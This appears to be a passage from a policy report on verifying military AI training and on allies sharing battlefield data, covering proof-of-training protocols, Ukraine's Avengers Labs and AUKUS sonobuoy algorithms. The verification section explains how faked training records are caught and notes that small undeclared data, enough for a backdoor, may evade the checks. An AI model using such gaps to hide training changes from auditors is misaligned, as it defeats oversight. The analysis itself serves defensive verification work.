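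2. The developer combines the fingerprints into a number called a seed, which fixes both the model's starting values and the order in which it sees the examples.
3. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, called checkpoints.
4. The verifier receives fingerprints of the data and the checkpoints, but not the files themselves.
5. Later, the developer loads the files onto a computer that both sides have inspected and that cannot communicate with the outside world. The verifier's software recalculates the fingerprints, checks the seed and tests whether the checkpoints fit the data. Only the result leaves the machine.

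The seed is s = H(H(d1) ∘ H(d2) ∘ … ∘ H(dn) ∘ r), where H is the hash function, d1 to dn are the examples, ∘ means joining end to end, and r is a number the developer picks. A developer who later swapped one image for another would get a different seed, and so a different order of examples, which would not match the checkpoints.

To test the match, Choi and colleagues use the fact that a model does unusually well on examples it has just seen. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they calculate

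M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d,

where loss measures how wrong the model is. If the record is honest, M is on average highest at the checkpoint straight after the model saw d. Checking 1 per cent of the examples was enough to expose invented checkpoints. The verifier can then rerun any suspicious stretch of training. In experiments with a language model of 124 million parameters, the tests exposed the methods of faking a record that earlier researchers had published.

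The tests would not reliably expose a small amount of undeclared data, and a small amount may be enough to create a backdoor. The protocol does not cover models that generate their own training data as they learn, and the tests might need changes for image models, which are often trained on the same images many times. Choi and colleagues call their methods an opening proposal and do not prove that they would catch more sophisticated cheating.

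A verifier can detect fabricated training records by rerunning randomly chosen stretches of the training. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) show that if a developer has fabricated a share s of the record, checking k stretches will expose it with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − s)^k. For at least a 90 per cent chance, the verifier needs 22 checks if a tenth of the record is false and 230 if only a hundredth is. The result holds only if the developer does not know in advance which stretches the verifier will choose.

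Zero-knowledge proofs offer stronger guarantees by letting a developer prove mathematically that a computation followed agreed rules without revealing its private inputs. In their review, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) show that these proofs are quick to check but very slow to produce. One earlier system took about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of an image-recognition network. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take more than three months.

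*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of that computation by proving something narrower. The developer commits to a finished language model, the verifier then chooses test questions, and the developer proves how well the model did on them. If someone adapted the method to images, an army could prove its detector's error rate on pictures chosen by a rival, without revealing the model. The army would be giving the rival information about the detector, which could reveal a weakness.

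| Method | What the verifier learns | Reported cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Whether the declared data fits the checkpoints | 1.3% of the original training, plus any reruns | Misses small additions |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Whether a run followed its declared plan | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining | Tested only on models of up to 500,000 parameters |
| Zero-knowledge proof of fine-tuning, in the review by Xia and colleagues | Whether each step used the committed data | 2 to 4 minutes a step, about 1,000 times the step itself | Too slow for long training runs |
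| Liang and colleagues | How a committed model scores on chosen tests | About 2 minutes for the parts measured in a 13-billion-parameter model | Does not show which data trained the model |

### What it would take to verify an agreement

Proof of training shows that a model came from particular data, but it cannot show that the developer has no other model. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore combine it with other checks. They describe six layers of verification, including security features inside AI chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, and protection for whistleblowers. States could start fairly soon on the measures that rely on people, but the technical layers would probably be open to evasion until researchers solve a long list of problems, such as how to recognise data designed to fool the checks. *Hardware-Level Governance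 of AI Compute* (2026) also rates proof of training as still needing research and development.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design for some of the missing equipment, a device that would record everything entering and leaving a group of AI chips so that a verifier could later look for undeclared work.

Hidden facilities are harder to deal with. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which include cryptographic proof of training. It concludes that finding undeclared computers is the first part to fail as violations require less computing power. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 leading AI chips, but may miss smaller ones.

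Proof of training has a serious weakness for military AI, because many useful systems are small. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to projects that use thousands of chips for months. A vehicle detector probably needs far fewer, and Choi and colleagues ran all their experiments on four graphics processors. An army could prove that one detector had never been trained on pictures of mobile missile launchers, then train another on those pictures in an ordinary office. Proof of training is therefore better suited to voluntary reassurance about a particular system than to enforcing a ban.

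Allies could use the simpler versions much sooner, because they can agree on a machine to trust. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a training platform that already handles image data and produces a signed record with fingerprints of the training data and the finished model. The owner of a closed platform could issue such records to its partners, making it easier to trace a detector's errors to the data that caused them.

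## Ukraine's battlefield data and the partners who train on it

Avengers Labs, the closed platform that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence runs, is the best-documented current example of a state letting foreign partners train military AI on its data. Most of the documentation comes from the governments involved, and journalists have added little to the official accounts. As a result, who joined and when is fairly easy to trace, but the terms the partners agreed to are much harder to find.

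### From drone cameras to labelled frames

Most of the images begin as video from daylight and infrared cameras on Ukrainian drones. Infrared cameras record heat, so they can pick out a tank with a warm engine at night. The video goes into DELTA, the battle management system that Ukrainian forces use to track events at the front. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, the team behind DELTA also built Avengers Labs.

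YAC News' *British defence firms get access to Ukraine's Avengers Labs* (2026) reports the ministry's claim that the platform holds sensor data covering more than 6 million object detections as well as the 5 million annotated frames. The labels include tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry, Shahed-type attack drones and reconnaissance drones.

At 25 frames a second, the dataset's five million frames would make under 56 hours of continuous footage, a tiny fraction of what Ukrainian drones record. Somebody evidently picked the frames from a far larger stock, and much of the dataset's value probably lies in that selection and in the labels.

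The ministry does not explain in its announcements who labels the frames, how many people check each one, or what they do with vehicles too blurred to identify. These choices affect what a partner's model learns. For example, Ukraine and Russia both use Soviet-designed tanks, so a model that can recognise a T-72 may not be able to tell whose it is.

*Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the ministry anonymises the data and delays its release to avoid endangering troops who are still fighting. The ministry has not said how long the delay is or what anonymising removes. A longer delay protects soldiers better but gives partners older pictures of a front where camouflage and tactics keep changing.

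### Two platforms with different jobs

Besides Avengers Labs, Ukraine runs a second training platform, the Brave1 Dataroom. Brave1, a government-backed group that supports defence technology companies, set it up in January 2026 with the American software company Palantir.

The Dataroom began with Shahed-type drones, which Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said would be its focus (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*). Ukraine's military commander, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said the same month that Russia could build more than 400 of these drones a day and planned to reach 1,000. Fedorov argued that interceptor drones would need to find and hit targets by themselves to cope with thousands of them. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence supplied the platform with daylight and thermal images that service members had collected.

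| | Brave1 Dataroom | Avengers Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Opened to Ukrainian companies | January 2026 | August 2026 |
| Software | Built on Palantir's products | Built by the ministry's DELTA team |
| Main contents | Aerial targets, especially Shaheds | Ground and aerial targets, and infantry |
| Ukrainian users | More than 100 companies by June | More than 30 companies by September |
| Foreign users | None at launch, because of the data's sensitivity | Britain and Denmark |

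The Dataroom figure comes from Hubina (2026), *Over 100 Ukrainian companies train AI on combat data via Brave1 Dataroom*, and the Avengers Labs figure comes from RBC-Ukraine's *Britain to test drone AI on Ukraine’s Avengers Labs platform*. Both figures originally came from the ministry.

A company can combine these platforms with other Ukrainian programmes. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's new AI platform trains weapons on five million frames* lists Avengers Labs alongside Brave1's weapons funding and Test in Ukraine, which tests weapons in combat. A developer could therefore train a detector in Ukraine, fit it to a drone there and learn how it performs at the front, a test that no peacetime army can offer.

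### How foreign partners got in

Ukraine had promised Britain data before Avengers Labs opened. In June 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, and President Volodymyr Zelensky agreed to feed front-line data sets into British production lines, according to ASDNews' *Front Line Drone Technology to Fuel UK* (2025). On 12 March 2026 the Ukrainian government adopted Resolution 310, which gave foreign access a legal basis. In April Ukraine announced a partnership that would let Germans train models on data from DELTA and other military systems, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026).

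Livingstone explains that Ukraine had already shared training data with allies but had not let another country use the platform on which Ukraine trains its own models. Britain's claim to be the first foreign partner therefore applies only to using the platform.

Zelensky and Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, signed an AI partnership in Kyiv on 24 August, and the practical terms followed on 25 September. Ukraine's ministry said that up to 12 British companies would be able to train and test models, but Livingstone reports that Britain was inviting up to a dozen to submit proposals, so fewer may be given access.

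Britain's Rapid AI Delivery Task Force will choose among them. It wants systems that keep working when communications are poor or satellite navigation fails, including swarms of drones that a few operators can direct. The winners must then wait for Ukraine to complete its export control procedures, which the ministry expected to take a few weeks.

Denmark joined on 18 November under a different arrangement. The agreement is with the Danish Defence AI Centre, part of the armed forces, so the Danish military can train models itself. The military may bring in companies and research institutions later. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence called Denmark "one of the first partner countries" on the platform, so there may be others it has not named.

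Ukraine tries to keep control of its data through legal rules. *Defence Innovations, AI and Intellectual Property in the Defence Industrial Sector*, a summary of Resolution 310 by the Ukrainian law firm Asters, lists extracting, copying and transferring the ministry's image databases among the forbidden acts. Companies must show that they have no links to Russia. Foreign defence authorities need a treaty or an access agreement, and the resolution excludes some states altogether, including those with serious gaps in their money-laundering controls.

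Trained models can leave Ukraine, since Denmark may use its results to develop defence systems. But Resolution 310 classifies AI models made under the scheme as military goods, and the ministry needs a permit from Ukraine's export control service to send such goods abroad. If that rule also covers partners' models, Ukraine could let a company train a model and still block its export, which would give it a second control after the ban on copying data.

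### What Ukraine receives in return

In exchange for access, Britain promised that its universities, researchers and technology companies would help Ukraine with urgent problems (UK Prime Minister's Office, *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning*, 2026). Two pilot projects involve three British companies, Sintela, Mind Foundry and Skyral. One turns buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that can detect intruders at military bases, and the other is exploring low-power AI chips for drones.

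Neither project clearly depends on Avengers Labs. The cable project uses Ukrainian data, but pictures of tanks are not necessary for a buried cable. The cable would first protect a British base from "protestors and hostile actors", which helps Britain more directly than Ukraine. Better chips could help both countries, though that project is still exploratory.

Ukraine may also have gained more immediate access to classified information on British components of SCALP, a long-range missile. Shortly before the signing, Burnham said that the missile company MBDA could release this information. DroneXL (2026) treats the permission as part of what Britain gave in exchange for the data. The UK Defence Journal describes it as a separate authorisation, and the British government mentions only that it preceded the deal. Governments often settle several matters on one visit, so the timing alone does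 not prove a trade.

The same difficulty arises with Denmark. When the two defence ministers met to sign the AI documents, they also discussed faster deliveries of air defence equipment and further Danish support. Denmark was already helping Ukraine and might have done all this anyway.

Money seems to have played only a small part, at least from what is public. In March 2026 Britain announced £500,000 for a team of experts at Ukraine's new Defence AI Center A1, RBC-Ukraine reported. That money supported the centre and did not buy data.

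### Official figures and what outsiders can check

News outlets in several countries have repeated the ministry's figures, but YAC News notes that no independent source has confirmed the number of companies using the platform or the claim that three products developed on it are now at the front.

The best-known figure is that the ministry's system detects 70 per cent of enemy targets. Calculating it requires a count of all the targets present. If reviewers counted only the vehicles that a person eventually spotted in the video, they missed the best-hidden ones, and the true share is lower.

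The missing false alarm rate matters just as much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system finds 700 of the 1,000 real targets in a set of videos. If it also raises 100 false alarms, seven in eight alerts are correct, but if it raises 2,100, only one in four is. An analyst could work with either system, but a drone that attacks whatever the software flags would be far more dangerous with the second.

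| Official claim | What would let outsiders check it |
|---|---|
| 5 million annotated frames | An audit of a random sample, including the labels |
| 70% of enemy targets detected | An independent count in the same videos, plus the false alarms |
| Up to 90% less time for analysts to search images | Timed trials that report the average as well as the best case |
| Three products in use at the front | Their names, and results from the units that use them |
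| Partners cannot take data out | A security audit of the platform |

British and Danish engineers will be able to judge some of this themselves, because poor data tends to produce poor models. But they have little reason to publish what they find, because their governments have presented the access as a success and a frank account of the data's weaknesses would help Russia.

A model that does well on the platform may also do worse in a partner's own country. Danish forces would need to know how well it recognizes a ship in the Baltic or a vehicle in a Danish town, but the published list of labels includes neither ships nor civilian cars.

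### Terms that remain unpublished

The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* is the only agreed text that Britain and Ukraine have published in full. It is short and not legally binding, and it promises "trusted safeguards" on data, intellectual property and exports without describing any. Ukraine has announced its agreement with Denmark but has not released the text. The table compares what is public with what is missing.

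| Subject | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial terms | Ukrainian companies train free of charge; other agreements must state whether access is paid | Any price for Britain or Denmark, and how long access lasts |
| Data rights | The data stays on the platform; Denmark may use its results | Who owns a trained model, and whether Ukraine gets a copy |
| Testing | Partners can evaluate models on the platform; Britain and Ukraine plan "joint assurance" | Who sets the tests, the pass mark, and what follows a failure |
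| Limits on use | Nothing specific | Whether a model may choose targets without an operator's approval |
| Onward transfer | Britain and Ukraine may extend results to trusted allies by mutual agreement | Whether companies may sell their models abroad, and to whom |

Some of the answers are probably in confidential documents. Under Resolution 310, each agreement with a company must specify the territory and period of use, the rules on confidentiality and subcontractors, how the ministry will monitor compliance, and the liability for breaches. Asters's list of these required terms does not include testing standards or limits on autonomy, but the list may be incomplete.

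There are good reasons to keep part of this secret, since a description of how the ministry monitors its platform could help a hacker, and a list of failed tests could help an enemy design decoys. Those reasons do not apply to the price, or to a rule that a person must approve each strike. Publishing that rule would give Russia little military advantage, and other states would learn something important about how the partners intend to use the models.

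Onward transfer is the largest gap. A ban on copying the images does not stop a British company from selling a drone that contains a model trained on them. Britain and Ukraine also want others to copy their method, which they describe as a way of developing and fielding military AI "that others can follow".

### Trust, dependence and bargaining power

The order in which Ukraine granted access suggests that existing trust made sharing possible. Ukraine let in its own companies first, then close supporters. Britain had already signed a 100-year partnership with Ukraine, and Denmark was already setting up joint production projects. This matches the history of exchanges between rivals, in which relations usually improved before the larger exchanges began.

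There is some evidence that the cooperation is durable. It continued even though Britain changed prime minister between the promise of June 2025 and the agreement of August 2026, and Ukraine changed defence minister between opening the data in March and admitting Denmark in November. But a change of minister is a mild test, and the partners have not yet had to keep sharing data through a serious quarrel.

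The platform's design also shows that Ukraine does not fully trust its partners. Ukraine makes them work inside its own system instead of sending them the files, checks companies' owners, and requires export permits. Partners also have to trust Ukraine, because they cannot inspect the images.

Prime Minister Yuliia Svyrydenko said companies wanted Ukraine's battlefield data so much because it "exists nowhere else in the world", according to Interfax-Ukraine. The ministry tells companies that they could hardly build a comparable dataset themselves. Fedorov presented opening the data to companies as part of the war effort, saying "we must defeat Russia in every technological cycle", RBC-Ukraine reported.

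The behaviour of foreign governments and companies supports Ukrainian officials' praise for their data, although the officials have an obvious interest in promoting it. Reuters reported in March that foreign allies and companies had sought access. Britain was also willing to have its companies train models on a Ukrainian ministry's system, under that ministry's rules. A state with good data of its own would have less reason to accept those terms.

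Ukraine has bargaining power partly because it gives companies only non-exclusive rights, so it can offer the same images to one partner after another. Partners will also have to come back for newer images, and Ukraine can set new conditions each time. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the arrangement would strengthen "sovereign capability" in Britain, but that capability would be only partly sovereign because it would need regular retraining in Ukraine's system.

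The same features limit how long Ukraine's advantage will last, because most of the supply of new combat images will end if the fighting stops. That gives Ukraine a reason to trade access to its data now for help that will outlast the war.

Ukraine also has competition from Enabled Intelligence, the American company that sells labelled drone footage of the war. At 25 frames a second, its half a million hours would contain about 45 billion frames, some 9,000 times the Avengers total. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the Avengers total covers labelled pictures rather than raw footage. If the company's labels are good, a NATO army could get part of what Avengers Labs offers without asking Kyiv.

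Ukraine also depends on its partners. The Dataroom relies on an American company's software, and Ukraine needs its partners' air defence equipment far more urgently than they need its images. Ukrainians could die if Denmark stopped supplying weapons, while losing access to Avengers Labs would delay some Danish projects. Ukraine's data has given it some bargaining power, but its partners still have more.

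Ukraine has also gained status. In a separate statement on defence cooperation, the UK government and Ukraine described Ukraine as a contributor to its partners' security and said they would seek to make it strong enough to help defend Britain against an attack.

### Deterrence and the spread of autonomous targeting

British and Ukrainian leaders justify the partnership mainly as a way to deter Russia. In their joint declaration, they call the technological edge of democracies "a foundation of deterrence", and Wes Streeting, Britain's defence secretary, said access to the data would help in "deterring our enemies".

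The reasoning is that Russia is less likely to attack a NATO member if it expects drones to find and hit its forces early, even under heavy jamming. Britain and Denmark have not fought a war like the one in Ukraine, and the images give them some of that experience without the losses. For a country that fears invasion, this is a strong argument.

Deterrence also depends on what Russia believes, and a closed platform hides most of the results. To get the full deterrent effect, the partners would have to demonstrate their systems, for example in exercises, which would reveal something about them.

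Critics can point to the uses of Avengers Labs that Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes. In one common scenario, an operator picks a target and the drone steers itself through the last part of the flight. In another, a drone enters an assigned area, finds a target by itself and acts according to the "mission logic". The ministry writes that such uses gradually reduce the need for continuous manual control. In *Over 100 Ukrainian companies*, it also states the aim of fitting every drone at the front with computer vision and AI.

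The labels include infantry, which makes this a harder problem than shooting down Shaheds. A Shahed has no crew, and few other objects look like it. Infantry may be wounded or trying to surrender, in which case the laws of war forbid attacking them. The ministry does not say whether its dataset includes examples of wounded or surrendering soldiers.

Both arguments rest largely on a drone's ability to keep working after it loses contact with its operator. This makes the drone harder for Russia to stop, and so a better deterrent, but it also means nobody can call the drone off. Britain's competition asks for systems that can operate with poor communications, so the rules on when such systems may attack matter a great deal. Britain has not published any such rules for models trained on Ukrainian data.

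Avengers Labs has drawn little public criticism so far. The OECD's *Ukraine Grants Defense Firms Access to AI Platform for Autonomous Military Drones* (2026) lists it as a source of possible harm, but software wrote the entry, and the OECD says that its monitor does not represent its official views. The entry is therefore weak evidence that experts are alarmed. The lack of criticism may only mean that few experts have examined the platform.

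Britain would probably be developing drones of this kind even without Ukraine's data. On 3 September the UK Ministry of Defence published *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, a tender for software to recognise military objects from swarming drones. The same taskforce sponsors the tender, but the notice does not mention Avengers Labs. The first stage was due to start on 16 September, before Ukraine had announced the terms for British companies. For later stages, the ministry promises "increasingly representative data", which might include Ukrainian images.

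On this evidence, sharing the data is more likely to speed up British work on autonomous targeting than to have started it. Even a speed-up is uncertain, because neither government has named a foreign model trained on the platform. Rozouvan's *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification* quotes a defence source who said in late August that Britain was still only considering the data for autonomous targeting and decision support.

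Partners who wanted the defensive benefits with less risk could start with images of attack drones, since these images mainly help protect cities and troops. Ukraine did not divide its data this way. At launch, it reserved the Shahed-focused Dataroom for Ukrainian companies, while the platform it opened to foreigners covers Shaheds as well as tanks, infantry and air defence systems. Locating air defence systems helps an army protect its own aircraft, but also helps it prepare to bomb.

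## Joint development of military AI among allies

Britain and Denmark use Ukraine's images to train their own models. Australia, Britain and the United States build some models together and run them on one another's sensor data under AUKUS, the defence partnership they announced in 2021. This work is part of Pillar 2 of AUKUS, which covers newer technologies, including AI and undersea drones.

### One algorithm for three countries' buoys

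The best-known joint AI project helps crews find submarines from the P-8A Poseidon, a Boeing patrol aircraft that all three countries fly. The crew drops sonobuoys, floating devices that each lower an underwater microphone and radio the sound back. Operators search for the faint tones of a submarine's machinery among the noise of waves, whales and merchant ships. An AI model can analyze recordings from many buoys at once and flag the most suspicious sounds for the operators.

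The partners started by putting one country's software on another's aircraft. In December 2023 Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, announced that British algorithms had processed data on US patrol aircraft for the first time. gCaptain reported that the three defence ministers said that month that their P-8As would process data from each nation's sonobuoys. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025), engineers tested new versions of the algorithms against one another in March 2025, and an Australian crew flew with the system during an exercise that summer. The officer responsible for the AI's ethical use said that it helps but does not make decisions.

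Britain has moved more slowly. In June 2026 a minister told Parliament that the Royal Air Force planned to fly the algorithms but had not yet done so, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Boeing P-8* (2026). Meanwhile, Britain was receiving data and lessons from its partners' flights.

Sonobuoy data is unusually sensitive because, according to the Australian Naval Institute, it shows what a country can hear, where it has placed its buoys and which submarines it is following. Even the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the AUKUS countries with Canada and New Zealand, guard it closely. Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the CNAS report who was then a Pentagon official, said the new algorithm let the partners "access and process sonobuoy data from each other's sonobuoys". Sharing this data is better evidence of trust than a ministers' statement, because each country reveals secret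 information to the others.

### Joint trials and the complaint about results

The partners have also tested drones together. Most entries in the table come from a list by the Australian Department of Defence. The first comes from the Australian Department of Defence (2024), and the last from Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026), which reprints a British government release.

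| Date | Place | What the partners tried |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | United States | Running AI from all three countries in sequence to detect targets |
| October 2024 | Australia and United States | Steering each other's drones from the far side of the Pacific |
| July 2025 | Australia | Using air, land and sea drones to find and delay a mock landing |
| Late 2025 | Australia | Adapting about 30 new systems at sea, with industry present |
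| March 2026 | Britain | Exchanging sensor data in near real time through a shared command hub |
| October 2026 | United States | Letting underwater drones divide up tasks with less central control |

According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *AUKUS* (2026), the partners also used the British trial to test early versions of an "AI Toolbox" for quickly training, retraining and sharing models. If an Australian crew recorded an unfamiliar submarine, engineers could use the recording to retrain a model and then send the model to the other two fleets. All three fleets would then share any errors the model had learned.

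Critics say that this activity has put little into service. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *AUKUS* (2026) lists stalled progress on Pillar 2 among the threats to the partnership. The UK Defence Journal's *AUKUS Pillar Two lacks focus and delivery say MPs* reports that, at an earlier hearing, committee members argued that the government could not point to any capability in use at scale. In the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), Bryce Barros proposes judging the programme by the time from an agreed military need to first use. The P-8A algorithm is one of the better results by that measure, yet it took more than a year and a half to go from an American aircraft to an Australian one of the same type.

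### Whether better detection threatens nuclear retaliation

Ballistic missile submarines hide at sea so that their country could still retaliate with nuclear missiles if an attack destroyed its bases. If China believed that AUKUS could find all of its missile submarines, crisis stability would weaken, even if the partners only meant to protect their own ships. A reliable detector of mobile missile launchers would also weaken crisis stability.

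China has some grounds for concern. In May 2026 the AUKUS defence ministers announced a joint project to equip undersea drones, with deliveries from 2027. Its aims include "superiority in anti-submarine" warfare, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore*. In 2018 the head of US Pacific Command said that China's armed missile submarines would be a capability that "must be countered".

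Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, quotes that remark but argues that such submarines will remain very hard to destroy for at least 20 years. He imagines ten US attack submarines looking for five missile submarines in 3 million square kilometres, roughly the area he assumes China uses. He makes the search easy by assuming that each searcher moves at 10 kilometres an hour and hears everything within 10 kilometres, that there are no false alarms, that nobody interferes, and that the searchers know which fifth of the area holds each target.

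If the targets stayed still, a complete search would take 63 days. Moving targets can slip into water that the searchers have already covered. The standard formula for a random search then gives the chance of finding a particular submarine within t days as

P(t) = 1 − e^(−t/T),

where T is the time a complete search takes, here 63 days. Stefanick calculates that after 180 days the searchers would have a 95 per cent chance of finding any one submarine and a 77 per cent chance of finding all five. After 60 days, the chance of finding all five is only about 10 per cent.

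Better AI might extend the detection range. Doubling it to 20 kilometres would halve T, and by the same formula the chance of finding all five within 60 days would rise to about 45 per cent. That would matter in a long war, but in a one-week crisis the chance would still be about 0.03 per cent.

The actual gains are probably much smaller. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examined technologies that might expose submarines, including quantum sensors and satellites. It found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound, improves detection, and that the improvement is gradual. AUKUS has therefore chosen the most promising method, but it is unlikely to make the sea transparent. Stefanick reports that neural networks still do worse when a submarine is faint against the background noise. Making a detector more sensitive also produces more false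 alarms, which crews have to investigate. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) finds that warming is shortening acoustic detection ranges in most of the areas it covers, so the sea may be getting harder to search.

China and Russia keep their missile submarines close to home, where air defences, ships and mines protect them, so a P-8A patrol aircraft would also have to drop its buoys within reach of enemy missiles. Stefanick considers US attack submarines the main threat to the missile submarines there.

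Drones do not easily solve the problem either. Stefanick estimates that trailing American missile submarines across 10 million square kilometres would take about 100,000 underwater drones, because when one drone's battery runs down, another has to be within signalling range to take over. He assumes a generous range of 10 kilometres. At the same spacing, covering 3 million square kilometres of Chinese waters would take about 30,000 drones, and China would be hunting them.

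AI may even help the side that is hiding its submarines. That side can leave sensors on its own seabed for years, collecting far more training data on local noise than visiting navies can. Pooling buoy recordings from three countries reduces their disadvantage but is unlikely to remove it.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) also concludes that claims of a transparent ocean probably exaggerate what cheap drones can do, but adds that narrow passages need fewer sensors. If AUKUS detected a submarine leaving port, an attack submarine could follow it for its whole patrol, avoiding the long search in Stefanick's example. Stefanick agrees that the most plausible approach is to start trailing submarines in peacetime, though this would tie up many attack submarines that the US Navy wants for other work.

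David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering in London, is less confident that submarines can stay hidden. He argues that AI is already making the ocean transparent to machines, which he thinks could discourage surprise attacks or start a new race to preserve secrecy. Sanchez and Stefanick make the stronger case on detection, because Sanchez compares the technologies one by one and Stefanick works through each step of a search.

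An accidental attack on China's missile submarines seems more likely than a planned one. In a war over Taiwan, AUKUS crews might hunt Chinese attack submarines in waters that also hold missile submarines, and sink a missile submarine by mistake. A model that could tell the two types apart would help a crew avoid this, if its government had ordered the crew to avoid sinking missile submarines. But the same model would also help a crew find missile submarines, and China could not tell whether the crew had orders to avoid them or to sink them.

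### How AI strains an alliance

In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin-Greenberg (2020) predicted that military AI would make it harder for allies to fight and make decisions together. Events since then have supported some of his concerns and complicated others.

Lin-Greenberg expected a divide between allies with AI and allies without it. During NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, only a few members had enough precision weapons and the training to use them, so they did most of the bombing, which caused resentment. AI could have the same effect. He assumed that the leaders would mainly be countries with money and a strong technology industry, but Ukraine has become a supplier to richer states because it has the data. Ukraine's role fits another of his points, that a small state can gain influence through expertise, as Estonia did in NATO with cyber defence.

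Secrecy is a harder obstacle. Allies often share only finished intelligence, such as a report that a missile site exists, and leave out the technical details that would reveal how they found it. Training a model can require the raw files that contain those details. States also worry that allies will misuse what they share. Lin-Greenberg notes that Turkey may have used intelligence shared for the fight against Islamic State to target Kurdish forces. The AUKUS buoy project shows that allies can overcome this reluctance, but Australia, Britain and the United States have exceptionally close intelligence ties. The three governments describe the algorithm only as an AUKUS project, although Norway and New Zealand also fly the P-8A.

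Lin-Greenberg suggests secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method that lets several owners run a calculation on their combined data without showing one another their inputs. An alliance could use it to pick out likely targets in members' satellite images. But the result can still reveal something about a member's inputs. If the system reports a submarine where only one ally could have had buoys, the others learn where that ally was listening.

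Incompatible systems cause more ordinary trouble. Lin-Greenberg describes how, even within the US military, drone video was kept on several networks and in different formats. AUKUS avoided part of this problem by starting with an aircraft that all three countries already flew. NATO faced the problem in Afghanistan, where more than three dozen states arrived with computer networks that mostly could not communicate with each other. NATO built a shared network, the Afghan Mission Network, and later used it as the basis for connecting members' forces elsewhere.

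Faster warfare leaves allies less time to agree. NATO faced this in 1978, when analysts estimated that the Warsaw Pact could prepare an attack in 14 days rather than 30. That left NATO's leaders four days to decide instead of a week, so they gave commanders more authority to order defensive measures on their own. Lin-Greenberg thinks similar delegation could help with AI, but accepts that a junior commander might use force when the allied governments would not have wanted it. The AUKUS trials provide little evidence about this risk, because moving data quickly through a shared hub is much easier than getting three governments to agree on a strike.

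### Wider groups and shared testing

NATO has 32 members, so it needs common arrangements more than AUKUS does but finds them harder to agree on. It adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024. Its 2025 data strategy sets out a system that could let members find and use one another's data. In March 2025 NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and uses AI to help headquarters staff identify targets and plan operations. This is a weaker form of cooperation than the P-8A project, because members can use a common tool without having built its models together.

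The AI Partnership for Defense is broader still. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center launched it in September 2020 with 13 countries, including some outside NATO, such as Japan and Israel, and it had 16 members by 2021. The Pentagon merged the center into a larger data and AI office in 2022. The partnership has focused on ethics, policy and good practice. It may have helped its members think alike about military AI, but it offers little evidence on what happens when states pool sensitive data.

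*Military AI Cooperation Toolbox* (Stanley-Lockman, 2021), a Center for Security and Emerging Technology paper, recommends that the United States start with agreements it already has. Eleven countries had bilateral agreements with the United States that let each side pay to use the other's test sites. Using an existing site is quicker than funding a new joint one, and allies have better reason to trust a system that works in their own conditions, which are unfamiliar to it. Australia was the only Indo-Pacific country among the eleven, so Japan and South Korea had no such agreement. The paper also recommends exchanging staff, sharing data and agreeing on common standards.

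The AUKUS partners have followed much of this advice by testing their algorithms against one another and holding trials in all three countries. An ally can learn from shared testing whether a model works, but not whether the supplier will keep providing it.

### Doubts about the United States

In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while it pressed Kyiv to negotiate with Russia. It resumed sharing after Ukraine accepted a proposed ceasefire. The United States had cut off information to extract a concession, and any state that relies on American data or software could conclude that the same might happen to it. American policy was enough to make allies doubt American promises, without the fake videos that Lin-Greenberg had worried enemies would use to create such doubts.

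European governments and companies have since put more effort into systems they control. In May 2025 the European Union created SAFE, a €150 billion loan scheme for buying weapons. Components from the EU, Ukraine or a few closely associated countries must make up at least 65 per cent of the total component cost. For complex products, including AI, the manufacturer must be able to change the design without a foreign government's permission. Helsing, a German defence company, and Mistral, a French AI developer, had already agreed in February to build military AI together.

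These moves are not a break with the United States. NATO completed its purchase from Palantir, an American company, only two weeks after Washington resumed sharing intelligence with Ukraine. European states seem to be trying to reduce their dependence while still using American systems they cannot quickly replace.

AUKUS has held up better. The Pentagon was reviewing the whole partnership when the Australian P-8A first flew with the joint algorithm in July 2025, and the work continued. All three countries have now reviewed AUKUS and kept it. But the partners need one another for submarines as well as software, so the survival of AUKUS is not evidence that a data-sharing agreement would last by itself.

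### More open to partners, less open to others

Joint development lets more people inside the partnership examine a military AI system. Engineers from three countries can find faults that one team would miss. The UK Ministry of Defence said in a later answer that the project agreement behind the AUKUS work on autonomy includes evaluating and improving the systems' dependability.

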